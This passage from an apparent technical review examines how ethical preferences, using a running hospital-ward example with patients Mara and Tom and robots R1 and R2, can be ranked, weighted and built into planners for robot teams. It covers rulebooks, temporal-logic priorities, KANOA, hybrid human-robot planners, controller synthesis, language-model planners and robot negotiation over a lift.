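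Zhong, Song and Pagnucco (2025) use Jedwabny's method in *Principles2Plan*, a prototype that helps people write the rules. The user uploads a planning problem and chooses high-level principles, such as privacy. A language model suggests rules for that situation, with an explanation of each. The user edits the rules and gives each ethical feature a significance level from 1 to 5. The model turns the rules into code, which the user can correct, and other software converts the code into action costs for a standard planner, Fast Downward. The user then sees the resulting plan beside the one the planner would have produced without the rules.

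This comparison shows users the effect of a number that might otherwise mean little to them. On the ward, a nurse could see that raising a grade would delay Tom by four minutes. But users have to read PDDL to check the code, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that most intended users can't.

In an earlier evaluation, the open model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B generated code successfully 82.2 percent of the time. The generated rules had an average similarity of 0.82 on a measure of sentence meaning. Newer models would probably write valid code more often. The similarity score is less informative, because two rules with opposite meanings can differ by only a "not".

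A significance level of 5 could be a weight, meaning that one violation counts as much as five at level 1, or a rank, meaning that one violation outweighs any number at level 1. Weights can also represent ranks if one violation at each level outweighs all possible violations at lower levels combined. With five levels and up to ten preferences on each, weights of 1, 11, 121, 1,331 and 14,641 would work, because violating every preference on the four lower levels adds up to 14,640. A user who enters a 5 should know which meaning the software uses.

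### Priority levels in temporal logic

In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) write each value as a formula in linear temporal logic, such as G ¬filmed for "Mara is never filmed", and sort the values into priority levels. To show why levels are needed, they describe a robot that has two values, "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open", and can satisfy only one of them. If the robot simply tries to satisfy as many values as possible, the two options are equally good.

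An ethical planning domain, in their terms, consists of a description of what each action does, a starting state and a value base (Ω₁, ..., Ωₘ), where Ω₁ contains the most important values. For each plan π, Sat(Ωₖ, π) is the set of level-k values that the plan satisfies. The software compares two plans one level at a time, beginning with Ω₁, and stops at the first level where they differ. Grandi and colleagues define two ways to decide which plan is better at that level:

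- In the qualitative order, π₂ is better than π₁ if Sat(Ωₖ, π₁) ⊂ Sat(Ωₖ, π₂). In other words, π₂ satisfies everything that π₁ does and something more.
- In the quantitative order, π₂ is better if it satisfies more values at that level.

On the ward, Ω₁ could contain the camera preference and Ω₂ the preferences for rest and a human escort. B satisfies the only value in Ω₁ and A does not, so B ranks higher in both orders. The orders differ when two plans satisfy different values at the same level. If one plan satisfies only Mara's preference for rest and another only Tom's preference for an escort, they tie in the quantitative order. In the qualitative order they are incomparable, because neither plan's set of satisfied values contains the other's.

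Robots also have practical goals, which Grandi and colleagues call desires. A number μ, the robot's "degree of morality", sets where desires rank among the value levels. In their example, someone blocks a robot delivering blood in a hospital. The robot can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which is annoying and, near the operating theatre, dangerous. Its first value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone. With μ = 3, the desire to arrive without delay comes last, so the robot asks. With μ = 2, used for an urgent delivery, that desire comes before not annoying people, so the robot sounds the horn. Near the theatre it asks in both cases, because avoiding danger still comes first. Grandi and colleagues would not allow μ = 1 for this robot, since its goals would then come before safety.

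The same idea works for a soft deadline on the ward. If meeting the deadline ranks below all three preferences, the robots choose C. If it ranks between the camera preference and the other two, they choose B. They also choose B if the deadline ranks first, because A and B are both on time and B respects the camera preference. The hospital could therefore adjust the plan to the urgency of the medicine without changing anyone's profile. But staff might be tempted to mark every delivery as urgent, so the hospital should decide who may change this setting and record each change.

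Grandi and colleagues also prove that comparing two given plans is in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows polynomially with their size. The software works out what each plan does, step by step, and checks every formula against the result. They prove that determining whether a better plan exists is PSPACE-complete, like ordinary planning. A simple algorithm can go through all possible plans while keeping only two in memory, but with ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ plans. So a robot could quickly choose B over A, but it might be unable to find out whether a fourth plan would be better than both. Grandi and colleagues accept that a robot may often have to settle for a plan that is not the best, and they want algorithms that guarantee a good approximation.

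The model is also very simple. It has one agent, whose actions are instantaneous and always have the expected effect, in a known environment where nothing else changes. Grandi and colleagues had not tested it on a robot. They think the public may accept robots more readily if the method is easy to understand. The method does make explanations easy, because one value, or one set of values, always determines which of two plans ranks higher. If Mara asks why R2 woke her, the answer is that the alternative was R1, which has a camera.

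### An ethical policy for an unmanned aircraft

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues had earlier used a similar order for unmanned aircraft in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. They wanted to give regulators evidence that an aircraft would behave ethically in situations outside its normal procedures. As Dennis and Fisher later stated the definitions, an ethical principle Eφ means that the aircraft's software treats letting φ become false as unethical. An ethical policy is a finite set of these principles with a total order, so that for any two principles, either one ranks above the other or they are equal. Their example puts harm to people first, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property.

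The software normally follows plans that its programmers wrote in advance, which it treats as ethical. If no plan applies or the current one fails, it requests alternatives from a separate planner, which labels each one with the principles it might violate. The software then chooses the most ethical plan, which is the one whose gravest violation is least serious. If plans tie on this, it chooses the one with the fewest violations of that rank, and if they still tie, it compares their violations at the next rank down.

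In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. Here a higher number means a graver violation.

| Route | Possible violations |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to the aircraft (1), collision with runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | Damage to the aircraft (1), collision with a person (3) |
| Continue straight on | Collision with a manned aircraft (4) |

The software turns left because the most serious violation possible on that route has rank 2. Adding the ranks would also favour the left turn, with a total of 3, but would tie the other two routes at 4 each. The order instead places the right turn above going straight.

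The paper's program listing reverses the ranks, giving 4 to damage to the aircraft and 1 to hitting a manned aircraft. Under the paper's own definition, an aircraft using those ranks would fly straight on into the other plane. Dennis and colleagues report that the software turned left, so this is probably a misprint, but it shows how easily someone could reverse an ethical policy by accident. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) verified that their program always picks the most ethical plan available, as far as it knows, but such a proof assumes the ranks are correct.

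One advantage of this design is privacy. The planner needs a list of the principles a plan might violate, but not the software's ranking of them. On the ward, an outside company could supply the planner without learning that Mara cares more about cameras than about sleep.

However, the method considers whether a plan violates a principle but not how badly. A plan in which R1 films Mara for two seconds counts the same as one in which it films her for ten minutes. In the brake scenario, the planner also labels a route with everything that might go wrong, so a small risk of hitting someone counts the same as a large one. The researchers coded the alternative routes by hand, so the scenario tests how the software chooses among plans but not whether it can find them.

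### Rulebooks

Rulebooks measure how badly a plan breaks each rule. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe them in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, part of their work on self-driving cars at nuTonomy. A rule is a function r that gives every possible outcome x a number r(x) ≥ 0, where 0 means full compliance. A speed rule could measure how long the car exceeds the limit, and a collision rule could measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. With these numbers, a car that has to break a rule can break it as little as possible.

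A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a preorder, which may rank one rule above another, make them equal or leave them unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if the following holds:

For every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

In other words, if x is worse than y on one rule, x must be better than y on a more important rule. If the rulebook ranks every rule above or below every other, this gives the same kind of level-by-level comparison as before.

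Suppose the ward's rulebook puts the camera rule above the rules for rest, a human escort and total time. Plan B is better than plan A on the camera rule but worse on the other three, so B ranks higher. Now suppose the rulebook leaves Mara's wish about cameras and Tom's wish for an escort unranked because nobody has decided which is more important. B is worse for Tom, with no higher-ranked rule to make up for it, and A is worse for Mara in the same way. Neither plan is at least as good as the other, so they are incomparable.

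Censi and colleagues do not reject any outcome as infeasible, because a car must do something even if every option is terrible. The deadline would therefore be a rule whose violation is measured in minutes of lateness. If that rule ranks first, A and B both beat C, as they do with a hard deadline. But if every plan is late, a hard deadline would leave the robots with no plan, while the rulebook would select the least late one.

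Engineers can refine a rulebook in three ways without reversing any of its strict preferences. They can rank two unranked rules, combine rules of equal rank into one (for example with a weighted sum), or add a new rule below all the others. The third is too restrictive for a ward. If a new patient also objects to cameras, ranking her objection last preserves every earlier comparison but treats her worse than Mara. Giving it the same rank as Mara's is fairer, but may change which plan is best for the patients already there.

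The car's planner needs a total order of the rules, so developers add priorities until every pair is ranked. In one test, a car has to pass a stationary vehicle. If keeping a safe distance ranks above staying in the lane, the car crosses the line; if the order is reversed, it stays in the lane and passes closer. Censi and colleagues used about 15 rules in their cars at the time, and estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups.

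### Weights, strict orders and partial orders

A weighted sum allows many small gains to outweigh a serious wrong. If B also broke a third preference of grade 2, its grades would add up to 6, and A would win at every value of w. The camera would then enter Mara's room to satisfy three minor wishes. Kolker and colleagues make the same objection with injuries and deaths. If an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are as bad as one death, which they think does not match intuition.

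A utilitarian could answer that small harms add up. Waking 30 patients may well be worse than briefly filming one, and a strict order cannot represent this, however many patients are woken. Weights also let a planner balance ethics against time, and existing planners can use them. These are good answers, but they do not help with setting w or resolve the earlier doubt about whether people's grades can be added at all.

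A strict order has the opposite problem, because a trivial difference at the top can override everything below it. Kolker and colleagues test the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla. In each ten-minute step without insulin, Hal has a 60 percent chance of dying and Carla a 10 percent chance. If Carla's life ranks first, no risk to her is acceptable, so Hal has to wait at home for a delivery more than three hours away and will almost certainly die. If their lives rank equally, the software has him take the insulin.

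In a similar case from the rulebook experiments, a simulated car cannot avoid a collision. It can swerve and hit a vehicle in the opposite lane, which would be its fault, or stay in its lane and hit one that is driving the wrong way. Swerving gives it more room to brake, so the impact would be slower. The car swerves if all collisions are treated equally, but stays in its lane and hits the other vehicle faster if avoiding at-fault collisions takes priority. Censi and colleagues present this ranking as a way to take liability into account, but the people in the cars might prefer the slower collision.

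Measuring violations by degree can make a strict order even harsher. If the camera rule ranks first and counts seconds of filming, a plan with 60 seconds beats one with 61, even if the 60-second plan wakes the whole ward. One solution is to ignore small differences, but this can make the ranking inconsistent. If differences of less than ten seconds do not count, 60 seconds is as good as 69 and 69 is as good as 78, but 60 is better than 78. Fixed bands, such as "under a minute" and "one to five minutes", avoid the inconsistency but bring back a sharp cut-off between bands.

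Defenders of strict orders can reply that a specification does not need many levels, and that several rules can share a level. Grandi and colleagues handle urgency by adjusting where the robot's goals rank, and they admit that their system is less suited to values that people satisfy by degree. Dennis and colleagues were mainly concerned with certification, and a regulator can check a short ranked list more easily than a set of weights. A strict order therefore seems best for a few serious matters that clearly differ in importance. Mara's rest and Tom's escort do not clearly differ in importance, so ranking one above the other would be arbitrary.

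Partial orders avoid arbitrary rankings but can leave undecided which plan the robots should choose. Censi and colleagues see this as an advantage, citing the maxim that "good specifications specify little". If nobody cares which of two plans the robots choose, engineers should be free to pick the one that is easier to carry out.

That works when people are indifferent. But a partial order also leaves rules unranked when people care a great deal and have not yet agreed. If the planner breaks the tie between A and B by choosing the faster plan, R1 films Mara to save four minutes, even though nobody said that time should decide the matter. A planner for the ward should distinguish between the two cases. It could choose freely between rules that people have marked as equally important, and ask the nurse about rules that nobody has compared.

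A hospital could combine the schemes, with hard constraints for anything a patient rules out, a few ranked levels for serious matters, and weights within each level. Rulebooks already allow weights among rules of equal rank. The hospital would still have to decide who sets the ranks. Censi and colleagues think regulators should set the priorities for safety and liability after public debate, and manufacturers can choose many of the others. The hospital could set the top levels in the same way, and Mara could rank her own wishes below them. But neither she nor Tom can decide alone whether her sleep matters more than his escort.

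## Computing a plan for a team of robots and people

Software must find plans for the ward before it can rank them. To do this, it must allocate each errand to a robot or a person, order the errands, and synchronize the robots and people who have to meet. In plan B, for example, the nurse must be at Mara's bedside when R2 arrives with the medicine.

The number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of errands. If each errand needs only one robot or person, R1, R2 and the nurse can divide up and order two errands in 12 ways. With ten errands there are about 240 million ways, even without accounting for waiting or failures.

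But a team also makes some preferences easier to respect. If R1 were the only robot, Mara would have to accept its camera or wait for the nurse. With R2 on the ward, the planner can send R2 instead. Tom's wish is only about who goes with him, so the allocation alone determines whether a plan respects it.

### Allocation and scheduling in KANOA

*Scheduling of Missions with Constrained Tasks for Heterogeneous Robot Systems* (Vázquez, Calinescu and Cámara, 2022) presents KANOA, a planner that first allocates tasks to robots and then schedules them. The user describes the mission in a domain-specific language, including the building, the tasks, and each robot's speed and abilities. The abilities include how long the robot needs for each task and how likely it is to succeed.

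In the hospital example, five robots have 100 time units to move medical equipment in two rooms and clean four patients' rooms. Moving the equipment takes two robots. A robot has to notify the patient before cleaning a room. KANOA can ensure that the notice comes first, but it cannot represent the patient's answer, so the schedule would not change if the patient said "not now".

For allocation, KANOA uses Alloy, a tool that searches for arrangements that satisfy a set of logical formulas. In simplified first-order logic, the main condition is:

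∀t: |robots(t)| = need(t) ∧ ∀r ∈ robots(t): can(r, t)

Every task gets the number of robots it needs, and each of those robots is able to do it. With m again standing for Mara's room, her objection to cameras could be one more formula:

∀t: room(t) = m → R1 ∉ robots(t)

Alloy would then never assign R1 a task in Mara's room. KANOA's mission language can already confine a robot to part of the building, which would have much the same effect. Either way, the ban lasts for the whole mission, so R1 could not enter even if Mara consented halfway through.

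KANOA next divides the robots into groups whose schedules do not affect one another. Two robots belong to the same group if a joint task or a fixed sequence of tasks connects them, directly or through other robots. The robots that move equipment can form one group and the cleaners another, which keeps each model small. If a patient wants no more than one robot in her room at a time, every robot that might visit her belongs in the same group, which would make the model larger. Vázquez and colleagues leave such limits to future work.

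For scheduling, KANOA uses a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states, a choice of actions in each state, and probabilities for what follows each action. A state records the time, each robot's progress through its tasks, and whether that robot has just failed. At each step, a robot either continues with its next task or waits for one time unit. Robots that share a joint task must start it at the same moment, so any that arrive early wait.

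The model checker PRISM then looks for a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. It calculates Pmax=?[F done], the highest probability that the robots finish their task lists. This is 1 if some schedule fits the time limit and 0 otherwise, because KANOA assumes that robots recover from a failed task and go on to the next one. PRISM separately calculates the probability of a mission without failures.

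A genetic algorithm searches through the allocations and task orders by repeatedly combining and altering the best candidates so far. In the hospital test it had 600 candidates (30 allocations with 20 orders each) and returned ten Pareto-optimal plans. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other candidate improves on it in one respect without being worse in another. One of the ten had a 63 percent chance of at least one failure, 6 units of idle time and a travel cost of 80. Another had a 42 percent chance of failure, but 28 units of idle time and a travel cost of 137. The researchers chose the failure rates at random, so these percentages don't describe real robots.

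In one schedule, the cleaning robots go back and forth between neighbouring rooms because the search did not find a better order. Each return to a room could disturb a patient, but KANOA counts only failures, idle time and travel.

KANOA took between 9 milliseconds and several seconds to find each workable schedule on a laptop, depending on the version of the mission. When one robot had to clean all four rooms, KANOA found only three schedules in about 15 seconds, because most task orders broke the time limit.

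### A hybrid planner for people and robots

KANOA assigns tasks only to robots. Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning*, treat people and robots alike as agents that can take on tasks. They define a planning problem as a tuple:

M = (A, L, T, Act, C, O, s₀)

A is the set of agents, L the locations, T the tasks, and Act the available actions (moving and doing a task). C contains the constraints, O the objectives, and s₀ the starting situation.

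Agents differ in three ways. PSuccess(a, t) is the probability that agent a succeeds at task t in one attempt, CostT(a, t) is the cost of doing the task, and Retry(a, t) limits how often the agent may try again. The case study is a vineyard in Portugal with two workers and two robots:

| Task | Worker | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Harvesting grapes | Cost 3, success 100% | Cannot do it |
| Monitoring the vines | Not assigned to workers | Cost 1, success 99% |
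| Identifying vine varieties | Cost 5, success 99% | Cost 1, success 97% |

The planner's cost function adds workers' fatigue to robots' battery use, so one unit of a worker's fatigue counts the same as one unit of battery charge. Weighting them equally is a moral judgment as well as a technical choice.

Planning has two stages. The first ignores uncertainty and uses a standard planner, which takes the problem in PDDL and looks for a plan that completes every task with as little travel as possible. The second stage turns this plan into a probabilistic model in which attempts at tasks can fail. A genetic algorithm tries different numbers of retries for each task, and PRISM calculates the expected cost and the probability that the mission succeeds, which must be at least 95 percent.

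In Vázquez and colleagues' vineyard plan, six of the ten tasks each have a 1 percent chance of failing. With one attempt at each, the mission succeeds with probability 0.99⁶, or about 94.1 percent, which is too low. Allowing a second attempt at just one of the six raises this to about 95.1 percent.

The same plan shows a weakness of the method. One worker does all four harvesting tasks and all three identification tasks, while one robot does the three monitoring tasks. With one attempt per task and one unit per move, the worker's share of the cost is 32 and the robot's is 6. If the robot also did the identification, it would need three more moves, but the worker's share would fall to 17 and the total from 38 to 29. The first stage does not find this assignment because it minimizes only travel, and the second stage cannot reassign tasks. The fatigue figures therefore do not affect how much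 work the worker gets.

The advantage is that the method can handle problems that are too large for a full model of every choice and every chance event:

| Test | Tasks | People and robots | Full model | Hybrid planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 and 1 | 35,081 states, 197 seconds | 14 states, 104 seconds |
| 2 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 134,581 states, 129 seconds | 36 states, 106 seconds |
| 3 | 3 | 2 and 2 | 270 million states, timed out | 398 states, 885 seconds |
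| Vineyard | 10 | 2 and 2 | Ran out of memory | 1.8 million states, 130 seconds |

In the first two tests, the full model found better plans than the hybrid planner, which also slows down sharply as the number of tasks increases. With four agents and tasks in random places, checking typically took about 80 minutes for ten tasks and four days for thirteen. These times varied widely, but planning would take longer than the mission on the ward.

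When something changes during a mission, the planner reuses as much earlier work as it can. In one scenario, a tired worker's probability of success at identification falls to 89 percent. The planner first checks a new set of plans with the same task allocation. Later, someone raises the minimum success probability for assigning a task to 90 percent, so the planner has to start again and can no longer give her that task. It takes the task away because her probability of success is below the minimum; tiredness alone would not have been enough. Vázquez and colleagues leave for future work a rule that would let people reject a plan.

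### Where a preference could enter

Neither planner takes ethical preferences as input, but an engineer could add them in several places:

| Form | KANOA | Hybrid planner |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | A formula that bars R1 from tasks in Mara's room | A condition that lets an agent do a task only if the patient accepts that agent |
| Cost | A count of broken preferences in the scheduling model | A penalty added to travel in the first stage |
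| Objective | A fourth objective, beside failures, idle time and travel | A third objective in the second stage, which could affect only the retries |

The place matters in the hybrid planner. If an engineer records Tom's dislike of robot escorts as a higher CostT for R2, the first stage will ignore it and may still send R2. The penalty has to go into the quantity that the first stage minimizes, for example:

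```
(:metric minimize
  (+ (travel_dist) (* 5 (preference_cost))))
```

Each action would then increase "preference_cost" by the grades of the preferences it breaks. The 5 has the same role as the weight w in the previous section, with travel in place of time.

A separate condition for permission would let the software give the correct reason for keeping R1 out of Mara's room, and would make the restriction easier to lift if she consents. Setting R1's probability of success there to zero would also keep it out, but the software would then report that R1 cannot deliver the medicine, when in fact Mara does not want it to.

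The retry limit can also reflect a person's preference. The vineyard robots may retry a task on a vine up to ten times, but Mara might not want R2 to knock on her door more than once.

### Controller synthesis as a game

These planners work with probabilities, so a plan can meet its target and still fail on a particular day. Controller synthesis aims for a guarantee instead. Engineers treat it as a game in which the robots make some moves and the environment, including people, makes the rest. The controller has to win against any moves by the environment that the assumptions allow.

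For a condition that must always hold, the software works backwards. It starts with the set of all states that meet the condition and removes those from which the environment can force the system out of the set in one step. It repeats this until there are no more states to remove. If the starting state remains, the specification is realizable, and the remaining states show which moves are safe. If not, it is unrealizable, meaning no controller can guarantee it.

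An unrealizable mission may still succeed on most days. If Mara might rest for the full 45 minutes, R2's errand is unrealizable, but she will often wake up in time. An engineer could add the assumption that she always wakes within 30 minutes. This might make the specification realizable, but the guarantee would not hold on any day she slept longer.

Schlossman, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Achieving Formal Guarantees for Human-Aware Controllers in Human-Robot Interactions*, used synthesis to manage a worker's backlog. A robot brings new work to her desk and takes finished work to an inventory station. The backlog runs from 0 to 100 percent in 30 units. Each delivery adds 15 units. Between steps, the backlog can fall by up to two units while the robot travels and up to five while it drops off finished work. The main specification is:

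G(BL ≤ 26) ∧ G(BL > 0) ∧ GF(RS = 0 ∧ HF)

BL is the backlog, RS = 0 means the robot is at the inventory station, and HF means the robot is holding finished work. The backlog must stay above 0 percent and no higher than 87 percent, and the robot must keep returning to the station with finished work. The environment controls how fast the worker works, whether people block the robot's path, and whether a drop-off succeeds on the first attempt.

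The specification is realizable only if the backlog starts between 30 and 86.7 percent, which is 9 to 26 units. The upper limit is set in the specification. The lower limit probably follows from how far the backlog can fall in the model before the robot delivers new work. The robot has to pass through two positions on its way to the desk, and someone may block each for one step, so up to four steps can pass before the delivery. The backlog can fall by eight units in that time. If it starts at nine, at least one unit is left when the new work arrives, but if it starts at eight, the worker may run out.

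The software took less than five seconds to produce a controller with four positions for the robot. Schlossman and colleagues then let a real robot operate by itself for 30 minutes, starting from a backlog of 40 percent. People got in its way, and the worker left for three minutes. The formal model did not include breaks, so the researchers had separately programmed the robot to wait for her return. In this test and two others, the backlog stayed within the limits.

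The experiment involved only one robot and one worker, and the researchers call their model of the worker a "toy". They assume that she works steadily whenever she has something to do. Their formula for her backlog depends only on the elapsed time, so if she slowed down, she could have more work left than the controller calculated.

Schlossman and colleagues included the lower limit because too little work can be boring and because they wanted to raise productivity. But the limit also guarantees that the worker never finishes, and some people would like to finish their work before lunch. A plan can be formally guaranteed to respect a person's wishes only if the specification includes them.

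### Relaxing a mission that cannot succeed

When a mission is impossible as specified, people may accept a substitute for part of it. *Optimal Control Synthesis with Relaxed Global Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kamale and Vasile, 2024) shows how to compute a plan once users have stated acceptable substitutes and given each a penalty.

Their missions use a temporal logic with time windows. In one example, the robots must visit A for two time units and B for three within the first five minutes, then C for one unit within the next minute:

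[H²A ∧ H³B]^[0,5] · [H¹C]^[0,1]

The user allows a visit to D instead of C with a penalty of 3, and a simultaneous visit to B and D instead of A with a penalty of 2. On the ward, a similar rule could let R2 leave the medicine at the nurses' station instead of taking it to Mara's room.

The software combines the mission and the substitution rules into one automaton, a graph whose paths represent all the acceptable ways to complete the mission. It then uses mixed-integer linear programming, a standard optimization method in which some variables must be whole numbers, to find a route through this graph and the map. The program minimizes the cost of movement plus λ times the penalties. Because the robots are identical, it only has to count how many make each move.

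Kamale and Vasile tested this with 30 robots that had to collect samples, monitor areas and upload data on a map of 20 places. The robots could complete the full mission when the first time window was seven minutes long. With a six-minute window, they could not collect one set of samples in time, so they used a substitute with a penalty of 5. When a whole zone was closed, they used two substitutes.

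Computing plans for six missions with three robots took between 0.8 and 30.8 seconds per mission. A simpler program without substitutions solved four of these missions in about 0.02 seconds or less but could not solve the other two. The researchers give no computing time for the 30-robot tests. In a separate test with a simple mission, going from 1 to 400 robots had little effect on computing time after an initial rise. Computing time grew exponentially with the number of labels for places and functions.

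This efficiency depends on the robots being interchangeable, and for Mara they are not. The program could count robots with cameras, robots without cameras and the nurse as three kinds of agent, but it would need more variables. The method also doesn't allow "not" in mission formulas. Kamale and Vasile suggest removing forbidden places from the map instead, but that would keep both R1 and R2 out of Mara's room.

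The researchers define the problem so that each penalty counts once, but their program multiplies it by the number of robots. With λ = 0.5, a substitution with a penalty of 5 therefore adds 75 to the cost for a team of 30, instead of the 2.5 given by the definition. A larger team would make longer detours to avoid the same substitution, even though the user's preference had not changed.

All the substitutions in these tests concern tasks, and the method does not account for who would be affected. A rule that medicine may go to the nurses' station is an operational rule if the ward manager makes it, but if Mara makes it, it describes what she is willing to accept. The calculation is the same in both cases, so the specification should record who made the rule.

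### When people's preferences are uncertain

People may not know exactly how much one aim matters to them compared with another. In *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences*, Chen and Parker (2021) let them give a range for each aim's weight. In a search-and-rescue example, distance has a weight between 0.2 and 0.7 and risk a weight between 0.5 and 0.9. The weights must add up to 1, so the possible combinations run from 0.5 for each to 0.2 for distance and 0.8 for risk.

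The software finds the best route for each of these extremes. One has an expected distance of 6.66 and a risk of 1.12, and the other has a distance of 8.89 and no risk. It then uses an integer program to build a multi-strategy, which can allow several actions in a state. Whichever allowed actions the robot takes, its expected distance must stay between 6.66 and 8.89 and its risk between 0 and 1.12. The program rules out as few actions as possible, so that the robot has alternatives if a road is blocked.

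This guarantee still allows a route that nobody with weights in the stated range would choose. For example, a route with a distance of 8.89 and a risk of 1.12 would be within both limits, even though it would be as long as the safe route and as risky as the short one.

Computing time depended more on the problem's structure than on its size. For a drone mission with 113,901 states, Chen and Parker solved the integer program in 15 seconds with narrow weight ranges and 44 seconds with wide ones. A scheduling problem with 57,086 states took between 15 and 133 seconds. But a problem about forming teams of sensing agents, which is closer to the ward, took about two seconds with 1,847 states and was still unsolved after an hour with 12,475. The drone mission was the largest problem, so these results do not match the paper's claim to handle more than a million states.

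The researchers also asked 100 people online about routes for a robot that had to balance distance, risk and collecting packages. They measured each person's preferences in four ways and used the differences to set the ranges. Participants chose a route based on their preferences over an arbitrary one 63 percent of the time, a modest result given how weak the alternative was. Participants found multi-strategies more informative than single routes 71 percent of the time, but did not clearly like them better.

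Plan A, in which R1 films Mara, is better if a grade point is worth less than four minutes, and plan B is better if it is worth more. If the hospital knows only that the value is between three and five minutes, a multi-strategy could allow both plans. In the experiments, wider ranges gave the controllers more freedom. As with the unranked rules in a rulebook, this freedom is harmless only if people are indifferent between the allowed plans.

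### Language models as planners

The methods described so far need someone to translate preferences into formulas or numbers. The L'Aquila group has proposed letting language models work from descriptions of people instead. *Realizing Ethical-aware Business Processes* (Pettinari, De Sanctis and Inverardi, 2025) introduced the idea of a process that combines an organization's obligations with individual values such as dignity. Janjua and colleagues (2026) developed this idea by using language models as planning components. They argue that fixed workflows cannot adapt to changing situations, different users or evolving preferences.

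On the ward, a fixed workflow might send whichever robot is free to Mara at two o'clock. A language model given her profile and current status could change the workflow to send R2 instead of R1 and have it wait until she is awake. It could also consider a remark such as "I slept badly, so please leave me until three", which has no obvious place in a list of graded dispositions.

Janjua and colleagues tried their method in an assistive care scenario with a proof of concept aimed at a real robot. They report that language models can generate personalized action sequences from structured patient profiles and prompts. This shows that the approach can work, but it provides no formal guarantee that a given sequence will respect the patient's profile. Even if a model got 99 percent of steps right, about 18 percent of 20-step sequences would contain at least one mistake, assuming errors were independent.

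Using a second model to review the plan would help only to some extent. Migliarini and colleagues found that different models' explanations of ethical judgments were conceptually very similar even when worded differently, so the reviewer may well make the same mistakes as the planner.

The Principles2Plan system of Zhong and colleagues offers more assurance because a conventional planner computes the plan. Even if the language model's rules are wrong, every action in the plan is possible in the planning model and the plan reaches the goal. A similar system could plan human-robot processes, with a language model proposing the steps and conventional software rejecting any sequence that breaks a hard constraint.

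### The gap between ethical profiles and team planners

No published system appears to feed complete ethical profiles into a planner that allocates and schedules tasks for several robots, although the components exist separately. KANOA and the hybrid planner handle teams but don't use ethical profiles. Grandi and colleagues rank plans by values, but for a single agent. Memon and colleagues use profiles when robots negotiate over a shared resource such as a lift, after each robot already has its task. Palmieri's doctoral thesis comes close, with methods for scheduling teams of people and robots that take account of workload, preferences and variations in behaviour, but these preferences are about how to work and are not graded moral profiles.

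The nearest work from the L'Aquila group and its partners, *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026), considers a single robot that is guiding one person when another asks for help. The robot uses both people's profiles to decide whose request comes first. In simulations with ten invented users, it made the expected decision in all 90 cases. Separate tests with up to 100 dispositions per profile mostly took about 1 to 1.6 seconds.

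Reichert and colleagues name robot fleets as future work. In a fleet, a second robot could help the person who has to wait, which might remove the conflict. But the fleet would need a policy for choosing that robot, and they suggest considering its distance from the person and whether it is idle. Mara would also want the policy to consider the robot's camera.

A first version of the missing link would not be hard to define. For each agent a and task t, software could add up the grades of the preferences that the assignment would break:

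penalty(a, t) = Σ rankₚ(d, C)

The sum covers every person p and every disposition d that p's current status activates and that a would breach by doing t. Under the grades from the previous section, if Mara is asleep, the penalty for delivering her medicine is 5 for R1, 2 for R2 if it has to wake her, and 0 for the nurse if she can do it quietly. The penalty for taking Tom to physiotherapy is 2 for either robot and 0 for the nurse. A team planner could minimize the total penalty along with travel or time.

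These penalties change during the mission. Once Mara wakes up, R2's penalty falls from 2 to 0, so a planner that allocates tasks before it schedules them may use the wrong figure. It would need to predict when she will wake, or plan for both cases and decide later. Either option makes the problem larger, and the hybrid planner already takes days with 13 tasks.

A team planner would also need information about everyone at once. The robot in the study by Reichert and colleagues stores two people's profiles while it decides between their requests, then deletes the data of the person whose request did not take priority. A ward planner would have to keep every patient's profile for the whole mission. To avoid this, the hospital could keep the profiles in separate software that chooses among the planner's proposals, as Dennis and colleagues did for their aircraft. But a planner without access to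 the grades might not produce the plan the patients would have liked best.

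## Negotiating when participants' preferences conflict

A team planner can consider only the preferences it has been given. Suppose R1 is taking Tom to physiotherapy and reaches the lift at the same moment as a visitor in a robot wheelchair. The visitor's ethical profile is on her phone, and when the planner computed Tom's route, nobody knew she would be there.

*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, a research agenda from the L'Aquila group, argues from cases like this that people's ethical expectations vary from person to person and change with the situation. Designers who fix ethical priorities in advance wrongly assume that these expectations are stable, similar and foreseeable. The agenda therefore proposes that designers specify "ethical meta-requirements", which set out how a system will collect and update preferences and detect conflicts between them, within legal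 limits.

Although the argument shows that designers cannot decide every outcome in advance, they can still choose a rule. A hospital could adopt "first come, first served" today and apply it to any stranger who arrives. Negotiation is worthwhile only if people would prefer its outcomes to those of a simple rule.

### Two robots and one lift

RobEthiChor negotiates using the graded profiles described earlier. Memon and colleagues designed it for resource contention, in which robots have tasks they cannot all do at once, such as using a lift or passing through a narrow corridor. Each robot acts for one user. The robot's ordinary controller detects the contention through sensors and passes the disputed task to the negotiation software.

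The robots then take turns making offers. An offer consists of the task the sender wants to perform and some of the conditions that hold for its user, such as "elderly". The first offer discloses one condition, and each later offer adds another, starting with those the sender's user grades highest. The robots never exchange grades.

The receiver scores an offer o by its own user's grades:

U(o) = impact(conditions disclosed in o) − impact(all conditions of the receiver's user)

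It then takes the first of these steps that applies:

1. If U(o) > 0, it accepts, and the sender's user goes first.
2. If it still has conditions to disclose, it rejects the offer and makes its own.
3. If it has none left but the offer it received was not empty, it sends an empty offer, so that the other robot can continue.
4. If the offer it received was empty, it ends the negotiation without agreement.

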